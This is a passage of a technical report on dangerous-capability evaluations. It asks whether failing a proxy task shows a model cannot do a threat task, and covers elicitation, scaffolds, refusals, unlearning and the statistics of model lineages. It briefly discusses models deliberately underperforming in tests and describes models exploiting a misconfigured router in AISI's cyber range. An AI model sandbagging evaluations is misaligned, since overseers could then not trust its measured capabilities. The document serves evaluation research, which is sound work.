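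On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The three-role scaffold beat the simple loop for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who used one scaffold for every model would therefore have tested some developers' models better than others'. Different tools may explain part of the difference, because the simple loop did not have the same set as the other two scaffolds.

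In the same experiment, a software fault accidentally gave one lineage a worse test. It interrupted many runs of Claude models with the two more elaborate scaffolds, while every run of GPT-5.5 and Gemini finished. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes the interrupted runs. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault affected the scaffolds that worked best. A problem like this could make all of a developer's models fail a proxy, and their failures would look like several separate violations.

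*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation had much larger effects than differences between model versions. Starace cites a result from Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a software engineering benchmark from 33 to 62.2 percent. Evaluators don't always spread this effort evenly across models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the rest.

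In a comparison of 33 scaffolds that Starace also describes, Ndzomga found that scores were hard to predict when the scaffold changed, but the ranking of models stayed stable. Pass/fail results can still change when the ranking doesn't. If a poor scaffold lowers every model's proxy score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but models that were just above the pass mark now fail.

The amount of computation a model may use during a test also affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. Their main experiment allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and let models resubmit answers up to 999 times. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath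 and Humanity's Last Exam, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally scored higher when the token limit was large.

A low fixed budget therefore hides more ability in newer models, which are the most likely to be able to do the threat task. If a short proxy fits within the budget and a long threat task doesn't, the table will make the proxy look like a prerequisite even if it isn't.

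### Refusals, fine-tuning and deliberate failure

Some models fail dangerous tasks because they refuse to try. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An evaluator who left these safeguards on and counted refusals as failures could rank the stronger model below the weaker one.

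How a refusal changes the table depends on which task looks more harmful to the model. If the model refuses the threat task, a real violation disappears from the table. But it might refuse a proxy that openly asks for an exploit and then complete the threat task because each step looks like ordinary network administration, which would add a false violation.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals and teach a model the format of a test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends enhancing a model about as much as a motivated attacker would, including by fine-tuning, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily train its safeguards away. More effort will always improve the result somewhat, and the paper leaves open how much is appropriate. Effort is also unequal because outside evaluators can fine-tune an openly available model themselves but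 need the developer's help to fine-tune a closed one.

Fine-tuning may also add a skill the model didn't have. If evaluators train a model only on examples of the threat task, it might learn that task without learning the proxy. The fine-tuned model's result would then be a genuine violation, which would matter to a safety case if an attacker could do the same training.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to handle. A developer could alter a model so that it fails dangerous tasks in tests, or a model could fail on purpose. More attempts don't help, because every failure has the same cause. Google DeepMind's paper suggests that active elicitation can help detect an altered model, and fine-tuning might recover the hidden ability. Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones is weaker evidence that a model is hiding an ability, because a model that lacks the easy skill would produce the same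 pattern.

### A cyber test with an unintended shortcut

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which a setup error changed the task. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the company's research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

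Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation of the error. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside.

Suppose an evaluator had used breaking into an outward-facing machine as the proxy and winning Zero Energy as the threat task. On the network AISI meant to build, winning might well have required passing the proxy. But a router error let models skip that step, so a model could fail the proxy and still win. That result would look like a violation, although the same model might have failed the threat task without the error. The Astra models might have won even without it. The next version of the test will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the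 shortcut mattered.

Other conditions also made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, there were no human or AI defenders, and one of Windows' protections for login credentials was off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolding or bigger budgets might improve them. That is reasonable for this network, but the results don't set a minimum for how well the models would perform on a network without the router error.

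A time limit could have changed the table. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a one-day limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have failed, and the two models would have looked far more different. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used 73.1 million tokens, which exceeds the 50-million-token limit for capture-the-flag tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data.

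Showing that a model's success rate is below 1 percent takes 299 attempts, which would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run.

### The same protocol or the best effort for each model

Evaluators can reduce these errors by giving every model the same prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts, or by working on each model until they can't improve its results. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at a wide range of matched budgets. They add that comparable tests can still fail to show everything a model can do.

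A fixed protocol is suited to comparing models or tasks under stated conditions, such as whether more models pass the proxy than the threat task when each gets ten attempts and 10 million tokens. But a model that fails under that protocol might still pass with a scaffold that suits it better, and Starace's results suggest that a common scaffold can put some lineages at a disadvantage.

Best effort is the right standard for testing whether a model can do a task at all, which is what an inability argument and the prerequisite claim are about. But evaluators decide when to stop, so a developer that wants the proxy to look easier than the threat task has a reason to keep working on the proxy after a failure and to stop early on the threat task.

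It would make sense to start with a fixed protocol and a large budget, then work harder on the failures that affect the conclusion. Failures need more checking than passes, because a pass is good evidence of ability under almost any protocol, provided the model didn't guess or benefit from a setup error. Evaluators should retest the proxy on models that passed only the threat task, since these may be false violations. They should put as much extra effort into the threat task for models that failed both, since these may be hidden violations. If they follow up only the apparent violations, they will remove the false ones but miss the hidden ones, which biases the results towards the prerequisite claim. Evaluators can guard against this by writing the rules for extra effort into the study plan.

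Easy control questions can reveal a faulty setup before the main test. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) checked its prompts on simple structures, such as one object or two stacked objects, and treated any failure as a defect in the prompt. This is a sensible way to spot unclear instructions, but *Humanity's First Exam* shows that good models sometimes fail easy tasks. The controls should also be separate from the proxy, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't delete every question that violates an ordering.

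A developer has to take the same care when testing the new model it wants to clear. In the earlier example, the new model had a 20 percent chance of being able to do the threat task. Even when the prerequisite claim is true, failing the proxy lowers that chance only to about 5 percent if the test misses the skill 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent if it misses the skill 1 percent of the time. A developer who validated the proxy with weeks of elicitation and then gave the new model one quick attempt would be relying on the 0.5 percent figure when the 5 percent figure applied.

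## Experiments that change one model instead of comparing many

Even if evaluators test a set of related models thoroughly and equally, a single ancestor may explain all the results. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a skill in one copy of a model and comparing that copy with an unchanged one. Both copies have the same ancestors, so shared ancestry can't explain a difference between them.

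### Creating a violation on purpose

Suppose a model can do both the proxy task and the threat task, and researchers remove the proxy skill without changing anything else. If the model can still do the threat task, they have created a violation, and the prerequisite claim is false. They don't have to wait for a developer to release such a model, which may never happen while every developer trains for both skills. If the model can no longer do the threat task, then in that model the task depended on the proxy skill. Researchers can't establish this from ten models that pass both tasks, because each may have learned two unrelated skills.

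Researchers can test two copies of a model on thousands of questions, which makes the result for that model very precise. But the result still covers only one model. Repeating the experiment on ten independent models would give a general rule no more support than any other ten clean results.

Most experiments of this kind measure whether one skill helps with another, but a skill is a prerequisite only if the other can't be done without it. Suppose a model completes the threat task on 80 percent of attempts with the proxy skill and 30 percent without it. The skill helps, since removing it eliminates 63 percent of the successes. But the model without the skill would still succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97 percent of the time, so a developer would be wrong to clear it because it failed the proxy.

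Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning check and Cui and colleagues' worked examples of prerequisites were also interventions, and their effects were small or inconsistent.

### Supplying and corrupting the earlier steps

The simplest intervention changes only the prompt. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested 12 multimodal models, which accept images or video as well as text, from six families. They broke 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones, with more than 33,000 questions, and specified which of the smaller tasks depend on which others. They then measured three kinds of accuracy on each task that has prerequisites:

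- **Natural capability:** the model gets no help with the prerequisites.
- **Intrinsic capability:** the prompt contains the correct answer to every prerequisite.
- **Resilience capability:** the prompt contains a wrong answer to every prerequisite, picked at random from the possible answers.

| Type of task | Natural | Intrinsic | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 51% |
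| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks. When they were given correct answers to the prerequisite steps, these tasks became their second-best category, so more than half of the apparent reasoning failures began in an earlier step. The benefit may be somewhat overstated, because many of the correct answers supplied came with marks on the image, such as a box around an object, while the wrong answers supplied were only text.

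Wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial tasks for all 12 models, but on cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 did slightly better with wrong prerequisites than with none. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can guide the model's reasoning, perhaps by indicating which steps to take. In long chains of planned actions, a wrong answer about the previous step raised accuracy by 12 percentage points at the first step and by 30 points from the fourteenth step on, where it helped as much as a correct one. Without wrong answers as a control, researchers would have attributed this benefit to the prerequisite itself.

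Hu and colleagues also measure how much each prerequisite matters on its own. Their N-score is the share of successes that disappear when one prerequisite changes from correct to missing or wrong, like the 63 percent in the earlier example. A strict prerequisite would score 1. Their S-score is the share of failures that become successes when the researchers supply one prerequisite. Supplying the single most useful prerequisite produced 84 percent of the gain from supplying them all.

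That prerequisite was rarely the one the models were worst at. In tasks with many prerequisites, the most useful one produced 76 percent of the full gain and the weakest one only 36 percent. An evaluator who picks the step that models fail most often as a proxy could therefore choose one with little effect on the threat task.

The main limitation is that these experiments change an answer but not the model's skill. A model that is given a wrong answer about an image can still look at the image and work out the right one. The experiments are more informative about what happens when someone else supplies a missing step. If a model can't find software flaws but can take over a network once it has one, an attacker could use another tool to find the flaw. The model's failure to find flaws would then be poor evidence of safety, even if finding one is a necessary step in the attack.

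### Training with and without the simpler skill

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. They invented people with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote questions that required either one fact or two combined. They then trained small models from scratch, using the Pythia architecture at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with five runs per condition at each size. Some models trained only on two-fact questions and others on both types. The first group received two or three times as many two-fact questions, so that both groups saw the same number of examples.

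At every size, models that also practised with single facts did better on two-fact questions, whether the facts were in the prompt or had to be recalled from training. When a question required both kinds of fact, models that had practised both simpler skills did best. Even the least clear of these differences was about 3.7 times the typical variation between runs, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The groups trained on the same number of examples, so the differences were not due to extra training either.

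This is good evidence that the simpler skill helps. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers would have to give single-fact questions to the models trained only on two-fact questions. Any model that could answer two-fact questions but not single-fact ones would be a violation of the prerequisite claim. If all of them had learned to handle single facts without practising them, the results would fit the claim.

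### Suites of models with known histories

Comparing models is also more reliable when researchers train the models themselves, because they know how the models are related and can vary one factor at a time. The largest such suite in this report is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), with 1,050 models that combine 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Pythia has only two data recipes. However, many of the 25 recipes in *DataDecide* are filtered versions or mixtures of the same collections, so they aren't independent sources.

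Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can be used to predict which data will produce the best large ones. When they compared two data recipes using models with 150 million parameters, they picked the better recipe for 1 billion parameters about 80 percent of the time, so about one comparison in five was wrong even though the larger models were less than seven times the size. They didn't test whether one skill requires another, but researchers could use their models to do so.

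Scores in the suite also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points among models that differed only in their random seed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a recipe that produces an average score of 51 percent would miss a 50 percent pass mark in about three in ten training runs.

### The order in which skills appear

Several open suites include checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used them to track 91 simple tasks in ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. Some tasks combine others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires the model to add the ending and capitalize every letter. The researchers recorded when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task, then compared the order in which the models reached that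 level on the different tasks.

The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. They learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The orders were similar even between models trained on quite different data. Liu and colleagues report that a separate project with fifty more Pythia training runs also found consistent phases of learning across random seeds and model sizes.

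But the result depends on what counts as having a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score early in training. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that the stable order partly reflects how hard it is to reach a particular score.

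The combined tasks are a more direct test of prerequisites, and the results were mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. If we take the component tests at face value, 29 percent of cases violate the expected order. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers used only about 20 checkpoints per model, and they counted a combined task as in order if the model first passed it at the same checkpoint as its components.

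Some violations may come from the tests. All three cases in which the combined task came before both components involve picking out a first letter. The separate test for this skill used phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined tasks used shorter inputs. A model could therefore fail the separate test and still pick out first letters well enough for the combined task.

Even if one skill always appeared before the other, this would not establish that the second depends on the first, since the first may be easier or more common in the training text. Checkpoints from the same training run are also not independent models. Suppose ten training runs produce 100 checkpoints that can do the threat task, and all of them pass the proxy. Treating the checkpoints as independent gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the violation rate. The bound rises to 26 percent if each run is counted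 once, and to 53 percent if each of the four model families is counted once.

### Withholding a skill from training

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld training on individual skills to find out what a model can learn without practising them. In their main experiment, they trained 30 chess models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the next move in recorded games. For some models, they switched off learning at every position where the player was in check, so those models never trained on how to respond.

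These models learned only part of the skill. At the end of training, a model with 64 million parameters gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a normally trained model. But when several legal replies were available, its top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the normal model and 30 percent by chance. The model had learned from the rest of the game which moves are good, but it often missed that check rules most of them out.

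The researchers also removed training on a related skill, avoiding moves that expose the king when it is not yet in check. This reduced what the models learned about check from the rest of the data by 63 percent. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 19 or 33 percent, roughly in proportion to the number of positions removed. The related skill therefore helped more than its share of the data would suggest, but the models still learned something about check without it.

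Skills that look almost identical can also be separate. A player can block some checks by putting a piece in the way, but not a check from a knight. When Marosi and Antal trained a model on replies to knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent in new positions with knight checks. That probability fell from 39 to 35 percent in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. This was a single training run, but it suggests that "responding to check" was at least two skills for this model.

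The results suggest that withholding training data is not a reliable way to keep a model safe. When the researchers restored the withheld training, the chess models acquired the skill with at most 0.8 percent of the data a new model would need, or 3 to 7.5 percent including a warm-up phase. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so they weren't just fast learners in general. A language model with 7 billion parameters also quickly regained much of its ability in Rust, a programming language that the researchers had mostly filtered out of its data. A model that fails the proxy may therefore pass it after a short fine-tuning run.

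### Removing a skill after training

Researchers can't usually retrain a large model without a skill, so they may try to remove the skill from the finished model, a method called unlearning. This can make two tasks look more closely connected than they are. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3 8B after other researchers had used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. All eight also lowered accuracy on other topics, especially closely related ones.

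If researchers remove a proxy skill this way and the model then fails the threat task too, the cause could be the removal method rather than a dependence on the proxy. In Rinberg and colleagues' results, the pattern of damage differed between methods, but each method produced nearly the same pattern on three other models. One of these, Zephyr 7B, is a tuned version of another, Mistral 7B. The evidence for a dependence is stronger if the model fails the threat task when the proxy is removed by several methods, but can still do the task when other skills equally close to it are removed.

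Unlearning can also leave part of a skill intact. Rinberg and colleagues found that the models did much worse on the original test questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics. Similarly, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 18 attempts to produce a specific language impairment by switching off parts of a model, only one of which produced it on both of the tasks tested. If the removal is incomplete, a model may fail the proxy test but still use the proxy skill to pass the threat task, and researchers would mistake this for a violation.

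A skill removed from a trained model can return quickly, as Marosi and Antal found with chess models. They applied a common unlearning method to models that had learned to respond to check, then resumed training with learning switched off at every position where the player was in check. Within 12 training steps, the models again gave 81 to 91 percent of the relevant probability to legal moves. Models that had never trained on the skill barely changed. Withholding a skill from the start is therefore a cleaner test, but it is far more expensive, and the same experiments show that the model may learn part of the skill anyway.

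*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) acknowledges that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it needs finer analysis. Such selective removal should be impossible if the removed skill is a true prerequisite for the other, but failing to do it with today's methods is weak evidence of a prerequisite.

### From one model to the next

Two models can pass the same test of a skill and still differ in how that skill combines with other skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments with small learned inputs that each teach a fixed model one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number. On two Qwen models, the researchers trained some of these inputs to work together in pairs, and the median accuracy on combined operations was 95 percent or more. They then replaced one input in each pair with one trained separately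 on the same operation, which scored at least 90 percent alone. Accuracy on the combined operations fell to 12.7 percent on one model and 0.5 percent on the other.

The test setup also affects whether a model succeeds. Across seven models, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent when the model had to apply two separately learned operations at once, and 88 to 100 percent when it could write down the first result before applying the second operation. A model may thus have every skill a threat task requires and still fail until someone gives it a better scaffold. The paper also cites work by Khandelwal and Pavlick showing that models sometimes solve two-step problems without calculating the intermediate result. If so, a step that people need may not be a prerequisite for the model.

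Small models trained on invented data may also be a poor guide to frontier models because of how they learn. Sun and colleagues trained theirs directly on two-fact questions, whereas general training may develop that skill very differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, did not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Neither experiment can establish which skills depend on each other in frontier models, which are much larger and go through further training.

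Dependence may also weaken as models improve. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the four strongest models generally lost less accuracy than the other eight when one correct prerequisite was missing, and they could often make up for it using the remaining ones. A newer model might still benefit from a proxy that last year's models nearly required, but depend on it less.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by experimenting on the new model itself. If the model fails the proxy, the developer can give it the result of that step and test it on a harmless substitute for the threat task. If the model still fails after thorough elicitation, it probably lacks something else, which supports the inability argument without any assumption about other models. If it succeeds, the argument depends entirely on the missing step, and the developer has to show that an attacker couldn't supply it.

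## How many models to test and how to choose them

Experiments on a single model can show whether that model depends on a missing skill. A developer that wants to clear future models when they fail a proxy also needs evidence that the link holds across lineages, including ones that don't exist yet. The number of lineages needed depends on how rare violations must be.

### Lineages needed for each bound

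Suppose one in ten lineages that can do the threat task would fail the proxy. Evaluators who test 29 lineages that can do the threat task then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such violation. If they find none, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 10 percent. The same binomial formula gives the number of lineages needed for other rates, counting each lineage once.

| Upper bound on violation rate | Lineages needed, no violations | Lineages needed, one violation allowed |
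|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Any genuine violation refutes the prerequisite claim, but a developer could still argue that violations are rare. Evaluators have to choose between the two columns before they start. If they plan to test 29 lineages, see one violation and then extend the test to 46, they will wrongly accept that violations are rare about 7 percent of the time, instead of 5, when the true violation rate is 10 percent.

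Showing which task is harder takes far fewer lineages. Only lineages that pass exactly one of the two tasks help to order them. If the tasks were equally hard, five such lineages would all pass the proxy only 3 percent of the time, so five that pass only the proxy, with none that pass only the threat task, are already fairly good evidence that the proxy is easier.

Survey researchers are advised to use larger samples. Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2014), in *Minimum sample size requirements for Mokken scale analysis*, worked out how many people must answer a pool of questions before Mokken's methods assign 95 percent of the questions to the right scales. They found that it takes 250 to 500 people if the questions are good and 1,250 to 1,750 if they are poor. Evaluators who are checking one ordering they have already chosen don't have to match these numbers, because sorting a whole pool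 is a different problem. But they have good reason not to search for proxies with Mokken's procedure when only a few dozen models are available. Watson, Egberink and colleagues (2018), in *What are the minimal sample size requirements for Mokken scaling?*, add that most research on these sample sizes uses simulated data.

### How many lineages there are

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If each developer had a model that could do the threat task, and all 12 of those models passed the proxy, the upper bound would be 22 percent, which is above even the 20 percent target. Assuming that every developer had such a model is optimistic, since three of the 33 only generate video and many of the others were far behind the best models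 of their time.

The number of developers is only a rough guide to the number of lineages, since one company may train several separate base models, and one company's model can be distilled from another's.

The number of models will grow much faster than the number of lineages. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the same compute threshold by the end of 2028. The higher figure exceeds the 299 cases needed for a 1 percent bound. But if 12 developers each produced an equal share of those 306 models, and violations had a correlation of 0.8 within each developer's models, the 306 would count as about 15 independent models.

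Linguists have the same trouble when they look for rules that hold in every language. They have around 7,000 languages to compare, but many are related. *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals* argues that comparing languages can very rarely justify the claim that a rule has no exceptions. Comparing frontier models from only a dozen or so developers can't justify such a claim either, but it can set an upper limit on how common exceptions are.

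### One model from each lineage

Suppose evaluators have the resources to test 24 models that can do the threat task. If violations within a lineage have a correlation of 0.8, the result depends heavily on how they divide those tests among lineages.

| Lineages | Models from each | Effective n | Upper bound if no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 12% |
| 12 | 2 | 13.3 | 20% |
| 8 | 3 | 9.2 | 28% |
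| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 46% |

Evaluators who have tested one model from each of eight lineages would learn more from testing one model from a ninth lineage than from testing a second model from each of the eight. The eight extra models would raise the effective n from 8 to only 8.9. Evaluators should therefore list the lineages first, using developers' records and fingerprints, and pick models from that list.

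Within each lineage, the most useful model to test is usually one that can only just do the threat task. A much stronger model will probably pass the proxy whether or not the threat task requires the ability to pass it. In the opening section's Rasch example, the model with ability 0 fails the proxy 27 percent of the time, while a model with ability 3 would fail only 2 percent. Models near the threshold also resemble the one the developer wants to clear, since a model that fails the proxy is unlikely to be far above the level the threat task requires.

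This often means testing an older version. Suppose a company's fourth version can take over a network but fails the exploit exercises, and its fifth can do both. Evaluators who test only the fifth will miss the violation. They can avoid this by starting with the first version in each lineage that passes the threat task, if the company still provides access to it.

Leaderboard ranks are a poor way to find models close to the threshold. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) estimated the general ability of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, allowing for each model's size, tuning and contributor. Their ranking broadly resembled the official one, but only one model in the official top 1 percent was also in theirs. A short pilot on the two tasks would be a better guide. Evaluators should then run new tests on the chosen models, because some will have looked close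 to the threshold by luck.

### What older and open models add

Including older and openly available models is the easiest way to get more lineages. Outside evaluators can repeat tests on open models years later. Open models may also be more varied. Jo and colleagues note that the Hugging Face leaderboard includes models from many kinds of contributors with different reasons for building them, but describe the models on HELM as all closed.

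But many of these models can't do the threat task, so evaluators have to substitute an easier task, and the result then applies to a different pair of tasks. Developers also used older methods to train the older models.

Pooling old and new models can also hide a problem at the frontier. Suppose evaluators test eight frontier lineages and 21 older ones, find no violations, and report an upper bound of 10 percent on the violation rate. If the true rate were zero among the older lineages and 30 percent among the frontier ones, they would still find no violations about 6 percent of the time. The 10 percent bound applies only to a population with the same proportions of older and frontier lineages. The upper bound from the frontier lineages alone is 31 percent.

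The older models are still worth testing, with results reported separately for the two groups. A violation among the older models would be useful early evidence that the proxy isn't necessary. The absence of violations should count for less, especially since Sha and Zhao found that the strongest models on one leaderboard differed from each other more than middling ones did.

### Rules to fix before testing

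Evaluators who can choose the proxy after seeing the results will probably find one that looks perfect. Suppose they have ten candidate proxies, and a fifth of the capable lineages would fail each one. If they test eight lineages, each candidate has a 17 percent chance of showing no violations. If the results for the ten candidates are independent, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one shows no violations.

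Researchers who pick the best of ten candidate proxies can allow for the search by dividing the 5 percent error rate by ten. Supporting a 10 percent bound would then take 51 clean lineages instead of 29. They can avoid needing the extra lineages by choosing one proxy for a stated reason, such as an analysis of the steps in the attack, and recording the choice before testing.

In the same document, evaluators should fix the pass marks, the number of attempts, the tools and token budget, and the conditions for extra elicitation. They should also record which models share a lineage, because this decision can change the bound as much as the test results do. If evaluators decide that two models share a lineage only after seeing a violation, or find faults only in the questions that produced violations, they can make almost any ordering hold.

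### Each new release as a prediction

Even in a careful plan, evaluators' knowledge of how existing models perform can influence their choice of proxy. They can avoid this problem by testing new releases. Before each release, they can publish the prediction that if the model fails the proxy, it will also fail the threat task, and then test it on both. This tests the inference the developer wants to make on a model that nobody could have used to choose the proxy. It also tests whether the relationship between the tasks holds when training changes, which a sample of old models can't do.

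Most releases will be weak tests of the prediction, because only models that pass the threat task count towards the 29 lineages, and a minor update to a tested model adds little evidence. Evaluators can look at the results after every release without correcting for repeated checks, because a single violation ends a clean run.

The main drawback is how long this takes. If five separate lineages a year became able to do the threat task, reaching a 20 percent bound would take almost three years, a 10 percent bound almost six and a 5 percent bound almost twelve. By then the first models in the series might have little in common with the latest. A developer also can't wait that long to decide on a release, so the predictions are more useful for checking whether a proxy in current use has begun to fail.

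### Why more task pairs don't replace more lineages

It is tempting to make up for the shortage of models with more tasks. A team with eight lineages could write 100 proxy and threat pairs, which would give it 800 results. To see what this achieves, suppose violation rates vary between lineages with a standard deviation of *s*ₗ and between task pairs with a standard deviation of *s*ₜ, and let *s*ₑ be the variation left over. With L lineages and T pairs, the variance of the average violation rate is

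*s*ₗ²/L + *s*ₜ²/T + *s*ₑ²/(LT)

Adding pairs shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Suppose the three standard deviations are 10, 10 and 30 percentage points. With eight lineages, the standard error is 5.8 points for 10 pairs, 3.8 for 100 and 3.6 for 1,000, and it can never fall below 3.5. Adding two lineages, with 100 pairs, would reduce it to just under 3.5, which is lower than any number of pairs could achieve with eight lineages.

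Rare kinds of lineage are an even bigger problem. If one lineage in ten learned to take over networks without using exploits, a sample of eight lineages would include none of that kind 43 percent of the time. Testing that sample on even a thousand task pairs would then show no sign of the exception.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample. NIST asks evaluators to state which they are estimating. A safety case has to generalise over models as well, so whoever writes one should also state whether they are describing the tested lineages or predicting the next one.

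Extra questions don't help much with estimating a particular task's difficulty either. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that uncertainty about a question's difficulty and other properties falls with the square root of the number of models that answer it, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many models. Using probabilities instead of passes and failures gave the same precision with fewer models. For longer tasks, the success rate over repeated attempts might serve the same purpose. Repeated attempts make each model's result more precise, but they don't add new lineages to the sample.

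More pairs are still worth having, because they show whether a result depends on a slip or on one oddly worded task.

### Analysing results from related models

Comparisons of languages show how much the choice of analysis can change the results. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed rules of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". The data supported 174 when they treated languages as independent, but only 89 when they allowed for common ancestry and contact between neighbours. Of those 89, 60 also passed a test of whether the two features had evolved together.

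The rules most like prerequisite claims did best, with 24 of 30 passing every test. One such rule is that no language has a special form for two of something unless it has a plural. This is encouraging for orderings with a clear rationale, but passing means only that the features are associated, so a rule that passes can still have exceptions.

Verkerk and colleagues also replaced their detailed family tree with a simple label for each language family. The estimated effects barely changed (correlation 0.93), but only 67 of the 89 rules were still supported. Evaluators who know a model's lineage but not its exact ancestry can therefore do a reasonable analysis, though borderline results may change.

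Four methods use such labels. None can replace the binomial bound when a table has no violations, because any subset or reshuffling of that table has none either. They are useful for results that vary, such as the gap between a model's success rates on the proxy and the threat task over repeated attempts.

Evaluators repeat the analysis, leaving out one lineage each time, to see whether a single lineage is responsible for the result. Wu and colleagues did this with the 11 lineage groups in their fingerprint study. Whichever group they removed, the chance that a pair of models from the same group scored higher than a pair from different groups stayed between 82 and 90 percent.

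For a safety case, a single exceptional lineage may matter more than the average. Suppose the proxy success rate is 40 points higher than the threat success rate in seven lineages and 40 points lower in the eighth. The average gap is 30 points, and it stays positive whichever lineage the evaluators leave out. But the eighth lineage is the kind a developer would wrongly clear, because its models do better on the threat task than on the proxy.

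**Resampling whole lineages.** Evaluators draw a random sample of lineages with replacement, as many as they started with, and recalculate the result using all the models in each. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval. Tieman and Markou did this 2,000 times with individual models, but when several models share a lineage, evaluators should draw whole lineages. With eight lineages, each one is missing from about a third of the samples, so a result that depends on a single lineage will have a wide interval.

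To test whether lineage matters, evaluators can shuffle the family labels among the models many times and check how often the shuffled families look as distinct as the real ones. In 10,000 shuffles, Wu and colleagues' real families were about ten standard deviations more distinct than the shuffled average, which is strong evidence that lineage matters for fingerprints. Finding no effect would be much weaker evidence that lineage doesn't matter, because a real family effect may not show up in a small sample. A null result therefore doesn't justify going back to counting every model separately.

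**Multilevel models.** These include a term for lineage alongside the usual ability and difficulty:

log-odds of a pass = θᵢ − *b*ⱼ + *u*ₖ + *v*ₖⱼ

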